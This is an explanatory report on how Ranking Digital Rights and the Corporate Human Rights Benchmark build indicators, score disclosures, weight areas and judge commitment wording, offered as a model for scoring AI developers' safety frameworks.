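# Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark as Models for Scoring AI Safety Policies

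## Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (CHRB) are non-profit projects that grade large companies on human rights. RDR assesses how internet platforms and telecommunications companies treat their users' privacy and freedom of expression. The CHRB covers industries such as clothing, mining and farm products, where the people at risk are mostly workers and communities near company sites. Both rely mostly on desk research. Researchers collect what a company has published about its policies, check it against a fixed list of questions, convert the answers into a score and publish the ranking online. Several groups now grade the safety policies of artificial intelligence (AI) developers in a similar way, but with far less experience. RDR published its first ranking in 2015 and the CHRB in 2017, so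 both have had time to encounter most of the problems with this kind of grading.

An indicator is a standard against which researchers score a company, and its elements are the specific questions they score one by one. Under indicator G1 of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), for example, a company should publish a formal commitment to respect its users' rights to freedom of expression, information and privacy. One element covers an explicit commitment on freedom of expression and the next an explicit commitment on privacy, so a company that commits to privacy but not to freedom of expression gets credit only for the privacy element. Averaging the indicator scores gives each company a single number, which makes the ranking a composite index.

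Disclosure means what a company has published about its policies or practices, as distinct from what it does. A phone company could fight every improper police request for customer records and still earn nothing on this point if it never publishes its procedure. Both projects show companies their draft scores and invite objections, a stage known as company engagement. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*, the scorers consider a change only when the company can identify a public document that supports it. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2020) followed the same rule, except that its researchers also used outside sources for serious allegations against a company. Conversely, a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (2015), the press release for the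 first RDR index, acknowledges that RDR does not track whether companies implement their policies and suggests that other researchers test them locally.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark both draw heavily on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) for their standards. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles on 16 June 2011. An earlier UN draft would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of human rights duties that states accept by treaty. John Ruggie (2011) recounts in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the report that presented the new text to the Council, that business and human rights groups disagreed over the draft, few governments supported it, and the responsible UN commission declined to act on it. The UN appointed Ruggie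 in 2005 to start afresh, and he gave states and companies separate roles. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with harm in which they are involved. Victims need better access to remedy. The principles create no new obligations in international law.

Under Principle 15, a company should have a policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way of remedying harm. The commitment is a public statement, approved at the company's most senior level and informed by relevant expertise, that sets out what the company expects of staff and business partners. Its operating procedures should reflect the commitment. In due diligence, the company continually assesses actual and possible effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether its response works, and communicates how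 it is dealing with the problem. If it finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, it should put the harm right or cooperate in doing so.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are easy to turn into a questionnaire. Scorers can ask whether a company has published a commitment, whether its board approved it, and whether the company describes how it assesses risks and what it did about the last ones it found. The commentary to Principle 15 expects companies to "know and show" that they respect human rights, so a company that keeps its good practice private falls short of the standard. Principle 21 adds that a company's communications should give outsiders enough information to evaluate whether its response is adequate, without endangering people or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality.

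The principles are not a perfect fit for scoring. Ruggie warned that they were no "tool kit" to take off the shelf, and that one size does not fit all in means of implementation. A ranking has to standardise what he left open, because it needs to ask the same questions of every company. Both projects make some allowance for differences between companies. RDR leaves out of the average any element that does not apply to a company, and the CHRB drew up separate lists of key risks for each industry and let a company explain why a given risk was irrelevant to it. Still, a company that meets its responsibility in an unusual way is the most likely to lose points.

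### Ranking Digital Rights

Rebecca MacKinnon founded RDR in 2013. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights* traces the project to her book *Consent of the Networked*, in which she argued that nobody was holding the corporations and governments that run the internet sufficiently accountable for their power over its users. RDR later recalled that MacKinnon was its only full-time employee that year and worked on a pilot method with the University of Pennsylvania and a loose group of fellows, interns and contractors. Sustainalytics, a firm that researches companies for investors, helped develop the index.

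RDR's design owes a lot to the Global Network Initiative, whose limits RDR set out to overcome. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Initiative in 2008 with civil society groups, academics and investors, after being criticised for assisting censorship and surveillance in China and elsewhere. Companies that join agree to an independent assessment of how well they follow its principles. Ranking Digital Rights' *Theory and Strategy* (2015) credits the Initiative with much of the groundwork but notes that it directly affects only companies that choose to join. MacKinnon, a founding board member of the Initiative, resigned in 2014 because board members see confidential company assessments. RDR doesn't need companies' consent, so it can rank those that would never volunteer, but it has access only to public information.

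The first Ranking Digital Rights index came out on 3 November 2015 and graded eight internet companies and eight telecommunications companies on 31 indicators. The method now has 58 indicators in three categories. The governance indicators cover a company's human rights commitment, senior oversight, staff training, risk assessments, dealings with outside groups, and channels for complaint. The freedom of expression indicators cover the rules a company sets for content and advertising, how it enforces them, how it uses algorithms to rank and recommend content, and how it handles government demands to remove material or shut down a network. The privacy indicators cover what data a company collects, infers, shares and keeps, its security measures, and how it handles demands for user information.

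RDR developed within New America, a research organisation in Washington, and moved on 1 January 2024 to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks some 2,000 companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals. The Alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America* presented the move as a way into a broader international coalition of benchmarks. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) introduces the seventh edition of the index, which covers 14 platforms and 43 of their services. It explains that RDR dropped Yahoo, despite its comparatively good record, because under private-equity ownership the company no longer fitted the Alliance's selection criteria.

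Since April 2026 RDR has been independent, with the non-profit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, providing its legal and financial home. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* attributes the change to funding cuts across civil society and pressure on organisations like RDR to take corporate money, lower their standards or close. It also announces a programme on the companies that supply generative AI. RDR's first publication under the new arrangement, in June 2026, ranked 12 telecommunications companies. RDR has ranked platforms and telecommunications companies separately since 2022, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) counts this ranking as the seventh evaluation of the telecommunications industry.

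### The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

RDR came out of journalism and internet activism, while investors had a large hand in the CHRB. The idea took hold in 2013. Steve Waygood of the asset manager Aviva Investors, who chaired the steering committee, wrote in the foreword to the pilot method that he had looked forward to seeing companies scored against the UN Guiding Principles and was frustrated that existing scores were behind a paywall. Aviva Investors joined five other organisations: Calvert Investments, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the Dutch investor association VBDO, and the research firm Vigeo Eiris. They spent two years consulting companies, governments, campaigners and academics in eight cities before the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2016) released its pilot method in March of that year.

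The first CHRB ranking, in March 2017, covered just under 100 large listed companies in agricultural products, apparel and extractives (mining, oil and gas). The CHRB added makers of information and communications technology in 2019, by which time the list had reached 200 companies, and car makers in 2020. These are still its five high-risk sectors. The CHRB began to merge into the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2019 and has stayed there, so the Alliance housed both the CHRB and Ranking Digital Rights for a little over two years.

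The CHRB's founders wanted to rank the 500 largest companies in the world. The current edition, which the World Benchmarking Alliance published in early 2026, covers around 100. Cole (2026), in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, contrasts the CHRB's depth with the Alliance's separate Social Benchmark, which covers 2,000 companies in less detail. Cole also places the CHRB's cutoff for newly published documents in late summer or early autumn 2025. The Alliance now scores companies in five areas: policy commitments, board accountability, the systems that carry the commitments into daily work, due diligence, and remedies and complaints. Nearly all of this appears in Principles 15 to 22 of the UN Guiding Principles.

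### Why publish scores

RDR and the CHRB have much the same theory of change, meaning an account of how their work is supposed to have an effect. Both expect that if they publish scores that people can compare, companies will try to raise their scores, and investors, campaigners and governments will use the results to push the companies that don't.

The CHRB's founders argued in economic terms that a company that makes workers or neighbours bear the cost of its abuses can raise capital as cheaply as a more careful rival, and so becomes more competitive. They called this a market failure and proposed to correct it by forcing information about companies' conduct into the open, where shareholders could price it and competitors could see who was ahead. RDR's 2015 paper focuses more on what happens inside companies. Some managers had never connected their work with human rights, and a list of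 concrete steps shows them what to do. Others were already persuaded, but told RDR's researchers that they needed evidence to win over their superiors.

RDR also expected lawmakers to notice its rankings, which bears on its choice of standard. During its consultations, some people argued that it would be fairer to grade companies against the law of their own country, since that law is what binds them. RDR refused, replying that checking compliance with national law is the job of regulators and that rewarding compliance would be counterproductive in countries whose laws contradict international standards on speech and privacy. It accepted that a company might therefore score badly largely because of where it is headquartered, and hoped that governments would dislike seeing their national champions at the bottom of the ranking. This approach is defensible if the score is meant to describe what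 users get, but it makes the score a poor measure of how hard a company's management has tried.

The CHRB's founders initially offered thin evidence for the theory. They cited an Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which 853 senior executives picked a public benchmark as the measure that would best help them meet their human rights responsibilities, but executives can say this without acting on it. There is better evidence that people use the scores. By the CHRB's own account, investors drew on them in talks with companies, and Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, quoted the 2019 results as grounds for mandatory rules. Researchers and activists in more than 40 countries have adapted the RDR index to local conditions.

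Besides being used by outsiders, the scores have to track something real, and the CHRB was careful about this from the start. Waygood wrote that human rights performance has no base unit like the metre or the kilogram, so the score can only be a proxy and a tool for engagement. A proxy based on disclosure rewards disclosure first, so companies that want a better grade will publish more but will not necessarily behave better. RDR recognises this danger. Its 2026 statement welcomes dialogue with companies on the understanding that its role is not to "facilitate transparency washing".

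### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These usually include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a system that escapes its operators' control. A typical framework describes the tests the developer will run, names a level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and lists the safeguards that must be in place before the developer proceeds. Anthropic published an early example in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

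People score AI safety policies for much the same reason that RDR scores privacy policies. The developer writes the document, decides what counts as dangerous and can revise the terms later, and outsiders rarely see the tests. The documents are also hard to compare, because one company may make a firm promise where another only states an intention. RDR had a mild version of this problem in its telecommunications ranking. Eleven of the 12 companies had published some kind of AI principles or commitments by 2026, and Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) describes most of these as high-level and non-binding. Counting only whether each company had a document would have given nearly all of them the same score.

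The people who grade AI developers have a weaker text to work from than RDR and the CHRB had. When RDR and the CHRB wrote their indicators, they could use a text that the Human Rights Council had endorsed, that businesses and campaigners had argued over for six years, and that set out in some detail what companies should publish. The promises made in Seoul are shorter and looser, and they come from the companies that the graders want to grade.

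## How a standard becomes indicators, elements and a score

Indicator G1 is RDR's version of the policy commitment in the UN Guiding Principles. In Ranking Digital Rights (2020), which sets out the indicators still in use, G1 has elements on freedom of expression and privacy, and a third on whether a company explicitly commits to human rights in developing and using algorithmic systems. RDR based the third element on a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, so one indicator can combine standards from more than one body.

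RDR words each indicator as something the company should do, and most elements as questions that begin "Does the company". RDR says it adopted this format to make it easier to collect data and calculate scores. A researcher can look in the board's terms of reference to find out whether a company discloses that its board oversees privacy, but has nothing to look up for a standard as general as "should respect privacy".

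Most of the skill in designing the index lies in dividing indicators into elements. Indicator G2, on oversight, has six elements because RDR asks about two rights (expression and privacy) at three levels of the company (board, executives and managers). A company with clear oversight of privacy at every level and none of expression gets half marks. Indicator G4a, on how companies assess the effects of government regulation, has 11 elements, including whether senior executives consider the results and whether an outside body checks the assessments. Each element of G1 is worth a third of its indicator's score and each element of G4a an eleventh, so the more elements an indicator has, the less each one affects its score.

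### Five answers

For each element, the researcher chooses one of five answers.

| Answer | What the researcher found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company's disclosure meets the element | 100 |
| Partial | The disclosure meets some aspects of the element, or is not comprehensive enough | 50 |
| No | The company has published something relevant, but it does not tell users what the element asks for | 0 |
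| No disclosure found | Nothing on the company's website answers the question | 0 |
| Not applicable | The element does not fit this company or service | Left out of the average |

"No" and "no disclosure found" both earn nothing, but the distinction is useful. Suppose a company has published principles for its use of AI that cover accuracy and fairness but not human rights. A researcher might reasonably answer "no" to the third element of G1. If the company has published nothing about algorithms at all, the answer is "no disclosure found". That answer depends partly on the researcher's search, which may have missed a page, so the company can correct it by pointing to the right document, whereas it would have to change its policy to change a "no". A campaigner would also want to know whether the company is silent or has published a policy that falls short.

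The indicator score is the average of the element scores. A company with the answers yes, yes and no on G1 gets (100 + 100 + 0) ÷ 3, or 66.7. If the last answer were "partial", the score would rise to 83.3. If the last element did not apply to the company, RDR would drop it and average the other two, for a score of 100.

### From one indicator to a company's total

RDR evaluates companies at several levels. For a platform, researchers usually examine the parent company and each service chosen for the ranking. For a telecommunications company, they also examine the operating company in its home market. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* explains that the telecommunications parents, except AT&T, did not sell directly to consumers, so their group policies alone would have left out the policies that apply to customers.

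Results sometimes differ between levels of a company. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*, the social network X.com still had a commitment to respect human rights in the 2025 edition, but its parent company did not. A single answer for the whole company would have left out one of those facts.

RDR then averages the services' scores, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026) states that each service carries equal weight. For Telefónica, the services are prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and fixed-line broadband in Spain. Hypothetical scores of 80, 80 and 20 on an indicator would average 60, however many customers each service had. Two of the three services are mobile, so an improvement to the company's mobile policies raises the average twice as much as the same improvement to its broadband policies.

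A company's total is its average across all the indicators that apply to it. RDR sets no weights for its three categories, but categories with more indicators count for more. There are 24 indicators on freedom of expression, 23 on privacy and only 11 on governance, though a few apply only to platforms or only to telecommunications companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with 54 for freedom of expression, 46 for privacy and 11 for governance. The plain average of these scores is 37, but ByteDance's total is 43 because its worst category has the fewest indicators. Microsoft's best category is governance, so its total of 50 is slightly below its category average of 51.7.

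Adding an indicator to an index like this also adds weight to its subject. Five of RDR's 11 governance indicators deal with risk assessment, so it makes up nearly half of the governance score. RDR may well intend this, but a reader has to count indicators to discover it.

### The older CHRB scale

Until 2024, the CHRB scored each indicator from 0 to 2 in half-point steps. Its requirements came in two tiers, Score 1 for the basic ones and Score 2 for the rest. Under the 2020 method, a company normally had to meet every Score 1 requirement before it could earn anything for Score 2.

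Where a capitalised OR separated two requirements, a company had to meet only one. It could earn its first point on indicator A.1.1, for instance, by committing to human rights in general, to the ten principles of the UN Global Compact (a voluntary corporate pledge), or to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Where a capitalised AND separated requirements, a company had to meet all of them for the full point and got half a point for meeting only some. A lower-case "and" joined parts of a single requirement, so meeting only some of those parts earned no half point.

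On the remedy indicator, for example, a company got 1 point if it publicly committed to remedy harm it had caused or contributed to. It got 1.5 if it also recognised that its own process should not block access to other remedies. For the full 2 points, it also had to commit to working with its business partners to remedy harm linked to them, and companies in the three industries covered by that version had to mention suppliers or contractors specifically. The CHRB called these extra industry requirements "locks".

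At first, a company that met a Score 2 requirement but not the basic one got no points. In 2018 the CHRB began allowing such a company half a point, though it still could not reach 1.5 or 2. Some indicators also carried double, half or quarter weight. The CHRB added up the points in each theme, divided them by the maximum available, and weighted the themes to get a total.

The scheme was based on the sensible idea that companies should get the basics right first. But a scorer had to remember the tiers, the capital letters, the locks, the 2018 exception and the indicator weights. The half point was also crude, because where a point had four requirements, a company that met one got the same half point as a company that met three.

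The scores were also hard to compare with those from the World Benchmarking Alliance's other benchmarks. Its *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020), for digital inclusion, used the same 0 to 2 scale for indicators, but gave every area equal weight and multiplied the final average by 50.

### The 2026 rules

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) dropped the tiers and half points after complaints that the scoring was complex and hard to reproduce. Each element is now scored independently, with 1 if the company meets it and 0 if not. The indicator score is the average of its elements, the area score is the average of its indicators, and the total is a weighted average of the areas.

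Some elements depend on others, even though the rules present them as independent. For example, one element covers whether workers have a channel for complaints, and the next covers how the company makes sure workers know about it and can use it in their own language. A company without a channel fails both. The new rules did remove the penalty for doing things in the wrong order, so a company can now earn full credit for an advanced practice while missing a basic one.

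The full CHRB method has seven areas. For the 2026 edition, the World Benchmarking Alliance applied only five of them, with fewer indicators in most. The weights below come from its *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025), and the last column counts the elements listed in that document.

| Area | Weight | Indicators | Points per indicator | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 8% | 4 | 2.0 | 8 |
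| Board-level accountability | 8% | 3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Embedding respect for human rights in the company | 25% | 7 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Human rights due diligence | 25% | 5 | 5.0 | 17 |
| Remedies and grievance mechanisms | 34% | 4 | 8.5 | 11 |

A hypothetical clothing company has a decent policy on its own staff and none on its suppliers' staff. It has a public statement committing it to respect human rights, which meets element A01.A. It commits to the rights that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has declared fundamental at work (A02.A). It limits the working week to 48 hours, or 60 with overtime (A03.A), and promises that overtime will be voluntary and better paid (A03.C). It does not expect its suppliers to make the same commitments on rights at work (A02.B) or on hours (A03.B), and it promises no remedy for harm (A08.A and A08.B).

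The company scores 1 out of 1 on A01, 1 out of 2 on A02, 2 out of 3 on A03 and 0 out of 2 on A08. The area score is therefore:

(1 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.54

Policy commitments carry 8 points of the total, so the company earns 0.54 × 8, or 4.3 points. Meeting either remedy element would add 1 point, and setting out its expectations of suppliers on working hours would add 0.67.

When an element or indicator does not apply, its weight passes to the others in the same group, which has the same result as RDR's practice of leaving it out of the average. For example, the three indicators on choosing suppliers, purchasing and mapping the supply chain do not apply to mining, oil and gas companies. The 25 points for embedding respect for human rights are therefore split among four indicators instead of seven, making each worth 6.25 points, compared with 3.6 for a clothing company. The World Benchmarking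 Alliance's *Scoring approach for WBA's 2026 benchmarks* (2024) accordingly tells scorers to avoid "not applicable" where they can and to give a reason where they can't.

### Partial credit or yes and no

RDR kept a middle answer, while the CHRB gave up its half points. The Alliance argues that binary elements are simpler and more transparent, that others can replicate the results, and that a computer can do the arithmetic. Replication is the serious argument, while the one about arithmetic is weak because a computer can average 0, 50 and 100 as easily as 0 and 1.

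A three-step scale gives scorers two boundaries to disagree about, between no and partial and between partial and yes, while a two-step scale has only one. RDR's "partial" is also the hardest answer to define, because it covers both disclosure that meets only some parts of an element and disclosure that addresses all of it in too little detail. Two careful researchers can read the same privacy policy and disagree about whether it is detailed enough. They would probably agree more often on a yes-or-no question, though the Alliance's paper has no figures on how often they do.

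To deal with the problem, RDR has a second team review the first team's answers. Staff settle the differences, then go through each indicator across all the companies, once before and once after the companies comment, a step known as horizontal review. Even so, RDR re-scored a small number of its 2022 answers for the 2025 edition after refining its research criteria. A small project that grades 14 companies can manage this. The Alliance grades 2,000 in its wider programme and applies the same scoring rules throughout.

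With binary scoring, researchers will probably disagree less often, but each disagreement will change the score twice as much. If one researcher answers "yes" and another "partial" on one element of G1, their indicator scores differ by 16.7 points. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", a disagreement on that element makes their scores differ by 33.3 points.

The other drawback of binary scoring affects companies that only partly meet the standard. A company that gave a partial answer to every element would score 50 under RDR's rules, but under a binary rule it would get 0 from a strict scorer and 100 from a lenient one. Binary scoring can also miss progress. If a company that had disclosed nothing published a vague but real description of its procedures, its RDR score would rise, but its CHRB score might not change.

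Splitting requirements into more elements partly solves this problem. If one element covers the company's own workers and another covers its suppliers', a company that deals only with its own workers gets half the credit without anyone having to judge what "partial" means. The CHRB does this often but not always. Element E04.A requires a company to describe its procedures for handling complaints, including how long it takes to address them and to inform the people who complained. A company that gives only the first timescale has met most of the requirement but, on a strict reading, gets 0. Under the old rules, the CHRB could have put a capital AND in the middle of the requirement and awarded half a point.

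In the full method, indicator A01 had one element for a general commitment to human rights and another for a commitment to the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The shortened 2026 edition kept only the general commitment, so a company now gets all 2 points for a single statement, whether or not it names a recognised standard.

Binary elements therefore work well when each contains one requirement that a researcher can either find or not find. Partial credit works better for matters of degree, such as how clearly a company describes its methods, provided that someone writes down what earns the middle score and checks that all scorers apply it the same way. An index can also use both. In either case, it helps to publish the answers for each element as well as the totals, so that readers who disagree with how the answers were converted into scores can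 redo the calculation.

### What a promise is worth

A company with perfect policy commitments and nothing else would score 8 out of 100 on the 2026 CHRB. A single indicator on remedies is worth 8.5. One element of that indicator, a complaints channel open to all workers, earns 4.25 points, about as much as the clothing company above earned for all its commitments.

The weight on policy commitments rose from 5% in the full method to 8% in 2026 only because the Alliance dropped two other areas from the score. The full method gives 5% each to policy commitments and board accountability, 15% each to embedding and due diligence, and 20% to remedies. The two dropped areas, specific practices and responses to serious allegations, make up the other 40%. The remaining weights add up to 60%, and dividing each by that total gives 8.3%, 8.3%, 25%, 25% and 33.3%, which round to the 2026 weights. Remedies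 count four times as much as policy commitments in the full method and, because of rounding, slightly more than that in 2026. Policy commitments also had a 5% weight in the 2020 method.

The weights are a judgement about what matters, and they can decide the ranking. The Alliance's scoring paper bases them on "transformation's narrative", its account of the change it wants from companies in a given field. Suppose one invented company has excellent policies and a committed board but does little to put them into practice, and scores 100, 100, 50, 20 and 10 in the five areas. A second scores 50 in all of them. If every area counted equally, the first company would lead by 56 to 50. Under the CHRB's weights it trails by 36.9 to 50. A company that wants to climb this ranking should write its policies, which cost little, and then spend its money on due diligence and complaints.

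In practice, commitments count for somewhat more than 8% of the score, because other elements build on them. Eight of the 25 elements on embedding respect for human rights concern how a company carries out, communicates or trains people on its human rights policy. Together they are worth about 7.3 points for a clothing company, and a company with no policy probably couldn't earn them. This fits the Alliance's reason for scoring commitments, which is that they show what top management expects and should prompt the internal work needed to keep them, though most of the credit goes to a company's account of that work.

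RDR gives a human rights commitment a similar value without setting any weights. G1, the indicator for an explicit commitment, is one of 58, so it accounts for about 2% of a company's total score, the same as the CHRB's A01. A company can gain far more by explaining what data it collects and how it handles government demands. Both benchmarks treat a commitment as necessary but easy to make, and give most of their points for details of how the company will keep it.

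## Which wording earns credit

A scorer who finds a relevant passage in a company's documents has to judge whether it commits the company to anything and how precisely it describes what the company will do. "We are committed to protecting your privacy" is a promise with almost no content. "We currently store call records for 12 months" is specific, but the company could switch to 24 months tomorrow without breaking a promise. RDR and the CHRB have rules for both judgments.

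### What counts as a promise

The CHRB's test is more mechanical. When an indicator calls for a policy commitment, the World Benchmarking Alliance tells its researchers to look for an explicit commitment, or another form of promise, to uphold the particular right or standard the indicator names. Ambiguous, vague or weak language is not enough. A research note gives examples, in which X stands for the right or standard.

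| Normally accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|
| The company commits to respect X | The company's commitments are consistent with X |
| The company is committed to respecting the rights under X | The company's commitments are informed by, or based on, X |
| The company adheres to X | The company strives to ensure X is respected |
| The company upholds X | The company recognises the principles of X |
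| The company endorses the principles enshrined in X | |
| The company's policy complies with X | |
| The company's policy is drafted in accordance with X | |

The phrases on the right fail for different reasons. A company that "strives to ensure" a right has promised only effort, so it can violate the right without breaking its word. A company that "recognises" a set of principles has acknowledged only that they exist. "Informed by" and "based on" suggest that the policy's writers read the standard, but they may have used only the parts they liked.

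In two cases, the wording that earns credit is close to wording that does not. "Endorses the principles" earns credit and "recognises the principles" does not, though it is hard to name anything that endorsing them requires and recognising them does not. A policy that "complies with" a standard passes, while commitments "consistent with" it fail. The Alliance gives no reason. Perhaps compliance means meeting every requirement, whereas consistency only requires that nothing in the policy conflict with the standard, which a policy can achieve by saying little.

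Even a debatable list of example phrases helps two scorers reach the same answer. Wikirate, a website that publishes data about companies, carries an older CHRB metric with the same rule but no examples, so anyone using that version would have to decide alone what "weak" means. But companies can read the list too. One that now "strives to ensure" workers' rights could change a few words and gain the credit without changing anything else. The new wording may still be worth something, since a company's lawyers probably wouldn't bother with "strives" unless the stronger wording exposed it to more criticism.

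RDR relies on a glossary it wrote for its researchers and has no list of qualifying phrases. A commitment is "explicit" if the company specifically states its support for freedom of expression and privacy. A "policy commitment" is a publicly available statement of official company policy, approved at the company's highest levels. Most of the other elements depend on the term "clearly disclose", which means the company explains its policy or practice in public material that users can easily find and understand.

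Under these definitions, credit depends more on who makes a statement, and where, than on the verb. An engineer's blog post praising free speech is not official policy, however strongly worded. Researchers scoring G1 can use a human rights policy, an annual report or a set of AI principles if it reflects official policy. They can rarely see board approval, so in practice they have to infer it from the kind of document. Users also have to be able to find and understand the text. RDR accepts a privacy policy that is one or two clicks from the home page or in another logical place, and looks for features that make it easier to read, such as summaries, section headings and a readable font size.

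The CHRB accepts a similar range of documents, from a separate human rights policy to a clause in a code of conduct. Most other information must be less than three years old at the start of the assessment year, but policies are exempt, so a company can keep earning credit for an old promise.

### Hard cases

The CHRB doesn't list "We support human rights" as wording that earns credit or as wording that fails. Under the general rule it should probably fail, because it expresses an attitude to a standard rather than a promise to uphold it. But a company could reasonably object that "endorses" earns credit and is no stronger. RDR defines "explicit" using the word "support", so "we support our users' freedom of expression and privacy" would meet that definition. The sentence would still have to be official policy, and G1 also requires the commitment to be "clearly articulated".

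The CHRB explicitly denies credit for "strive to", so "We strive to respect privacy" fails its test. RDR has no such rule, and its researchers could score the sentence "partial", an option CHRB scorers no longer have.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), for example, reproduces the social network X's statement as it stood in August 2025. X describes defending and respecting the user's voice as a core value, which it calls "a two-part commitment to freedom of expression and privacy". It says the commitment is global, grounded in the US Bill of Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, and informed by various other sources, including the UN Guiding Principles.

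This statement is fairly good by RDR's definitions. It names both rights and uses the word "commitment". X says that the value is central at every level up to the board, but does not say that the board approved the text. The statement is much weaker by the CHRB's list. The CHRB does not cover social networks, but if it did, X would miss the full method's element on commitment to the UN Guiding Principles, because the Alliance rejects the phrase "informed by". X might also miss the element on human rights in general, since it promises to respect only two of them.

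Credit also depends on who makes the promise. In RDR's 2025 edition, X.com had a commitment but its parent company had no corresponding one. RDR's definition requires approval at the top of the company, so a page about one service can't stand in for a group policy. This matters because a parent company controls its services' money and staff and can rewrite their rules. RDR also found that X stopped disclosing any structures for overseeing human rights after going private, so it no longer told users who was responsible for keeping the service's promise.

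In one place, RDR gives credit for something a company has not spelled out. Two elements of indicator G3 cover whether employees can use a whistleblower programme to report concerns about users' freedom of expression and about their privacy. Normally the company should specify that the programme covers these subjects, but RDR allows credit for a general programme if the company has committed itself to the two rights elsewhere in a way that makes clear it would consider such complaints.

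This allowance is sensible up to a point. RDR's glossary describes a whistleblower programme as a channel for any alleged malfeasance, and a company with a working hotline is unlikely to turn away someone reporting a privacy violation. But the allowance also lets a company with an old, general hotline gain points on G3 by publishing a human rights commitment, without changing the hotline. It also requires judgement from scorers. X has an ethics helpline, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes its description as a tool for addressing "fraud and other misconduct in the workplace". A strict scorer would say that X has not made clear that the helpline is for an engineer worried about handing a user's messages to a government, while a lenient one could point to X's statement on expression and privacy.

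RDR does not extend the allowance to staff training, and under G2 it expects the description of an oversight committee to name both rights. The CHRB avoids the problem with a broader requirement for complaints channels, which covers any mechanism that lets all workers raise concerns related to the company, so a general hotline qualifies without inference.

### How the benchmarks reward precision

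When Ranking Digital Rights published its telecommunications ranking in June 2026, it called on the companies to "move beyond broad commitments" and give more detail about their practices. Many elements of both benchmarks are worded so that a broad statement earns little or no credit.

One way to make partial credit clearer is to split a compound question. In 2015 a single Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) indicator covered how companies respond to outside requests to remove content, whether from governments or private parties. According to RDR's *Summary of revisions to the 2017 Corporate Accountability Index research methodology* (2016), some companies got partial credit because they covered both kinds of request in too little detail, and others because they gave enough detail on only one. RDR therefore split the elements, and F5 is now two indicators. F5a covers demands from governments and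 courts, including civil cases that private parties bring in court. F5b covers private processes, such as copyright notices under US law or requests under the European "right to be forgotten".

RDR found the same problem with mobile phone services. It had scored prepaid and postpaid services together, and many companies received partial credit because their disclosure was adequate for only one. From 2017 it scored them separately.

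Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) shows how much a combined question can hide. It groups indicators into themes, including one for government demands and one for private requests, each covering both content and user data. Apple scored 72% on government demands and 13% on private requests, while the South Korean company Kakao scored 55% and 29%. A simple average of the two themes would give Apple 42.5% and Kakao 42%. Separate scores let a campaigner see that Apple's main gap is in private requests.

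After the 2015 index, RDR concluded that companies were inconsistent in how much they explained about the data they held, so it added the phrase "each type of user information" to several elements in indicators P3 to P7. These indicators cover the collection, sharing, use and retention of data and users' control over it. If a company says that it collects six types of information, RDR expects it to state how long it keeps each one. A company that gives a retention period for billing records but not for location data has met only part of the element.

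In 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) credited Deutsche Telekom with greater transparency after the company published a detailed list of partners, specifying what data it shares and with whom. RDR's P4 has one element for the types of third party that receive each type of information and another for their names, so "we share data with trusted partners" would earn very little credit.

This method's weakness is that the company defines the types. A company that divides its data into 20 types has to give 20 retention periods, while one that uses only "account data" and "usage data" has to give two. RDR partly guards against this with a separate element on whether the company clearly discloses what types of data it collects, but a scorer still has to decide when a type is too broad to be informative.

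Numerical requirements leave less room for dispute. On working hours, the CHRB requires a company either to commit to the relevant ILO standards or to state that workers will not have to work more than 48 hours in a regular week, or 60 with overtime. A promise of "reasonable working hours" earns no credit. Because the CHRB scores each element as met or unmet, a 50-hour regular week earns no more than having no limit, and a 40-hour week earns no more than a 48-hour one. RDR uses numbers mostly to set how often companies should report. It expects them to publish data at least four times a year on content they remove for breaking their rules, and at least once a year on government demands, with exact counts of those demands rather than ranges.

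In the CHRB's due diligence section, the World Benchmarking Alliance also gives credit for an example of specific action within the last three years on at least one of the company's main human rights issues, of a lesson the company learned while checking whether its actions worked, and of how it communicated with affected people about an issue they had raised. Under the 2026 weights, these three elements are worth about 5.4 points out of 100, two-thirds as much as all the policy commitments together.

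An example is harder to copy from a competitor's policy than a general description, and it gives journalists or unions something to check. But the company chooses the example and will probably pick a flattering one. The wording on specific actions also covers those "taken or to be taken", so a company can meet it with a plan. RDR's F5 is softer, giving credit for either clear guidance or examples showing how a company handles demands.

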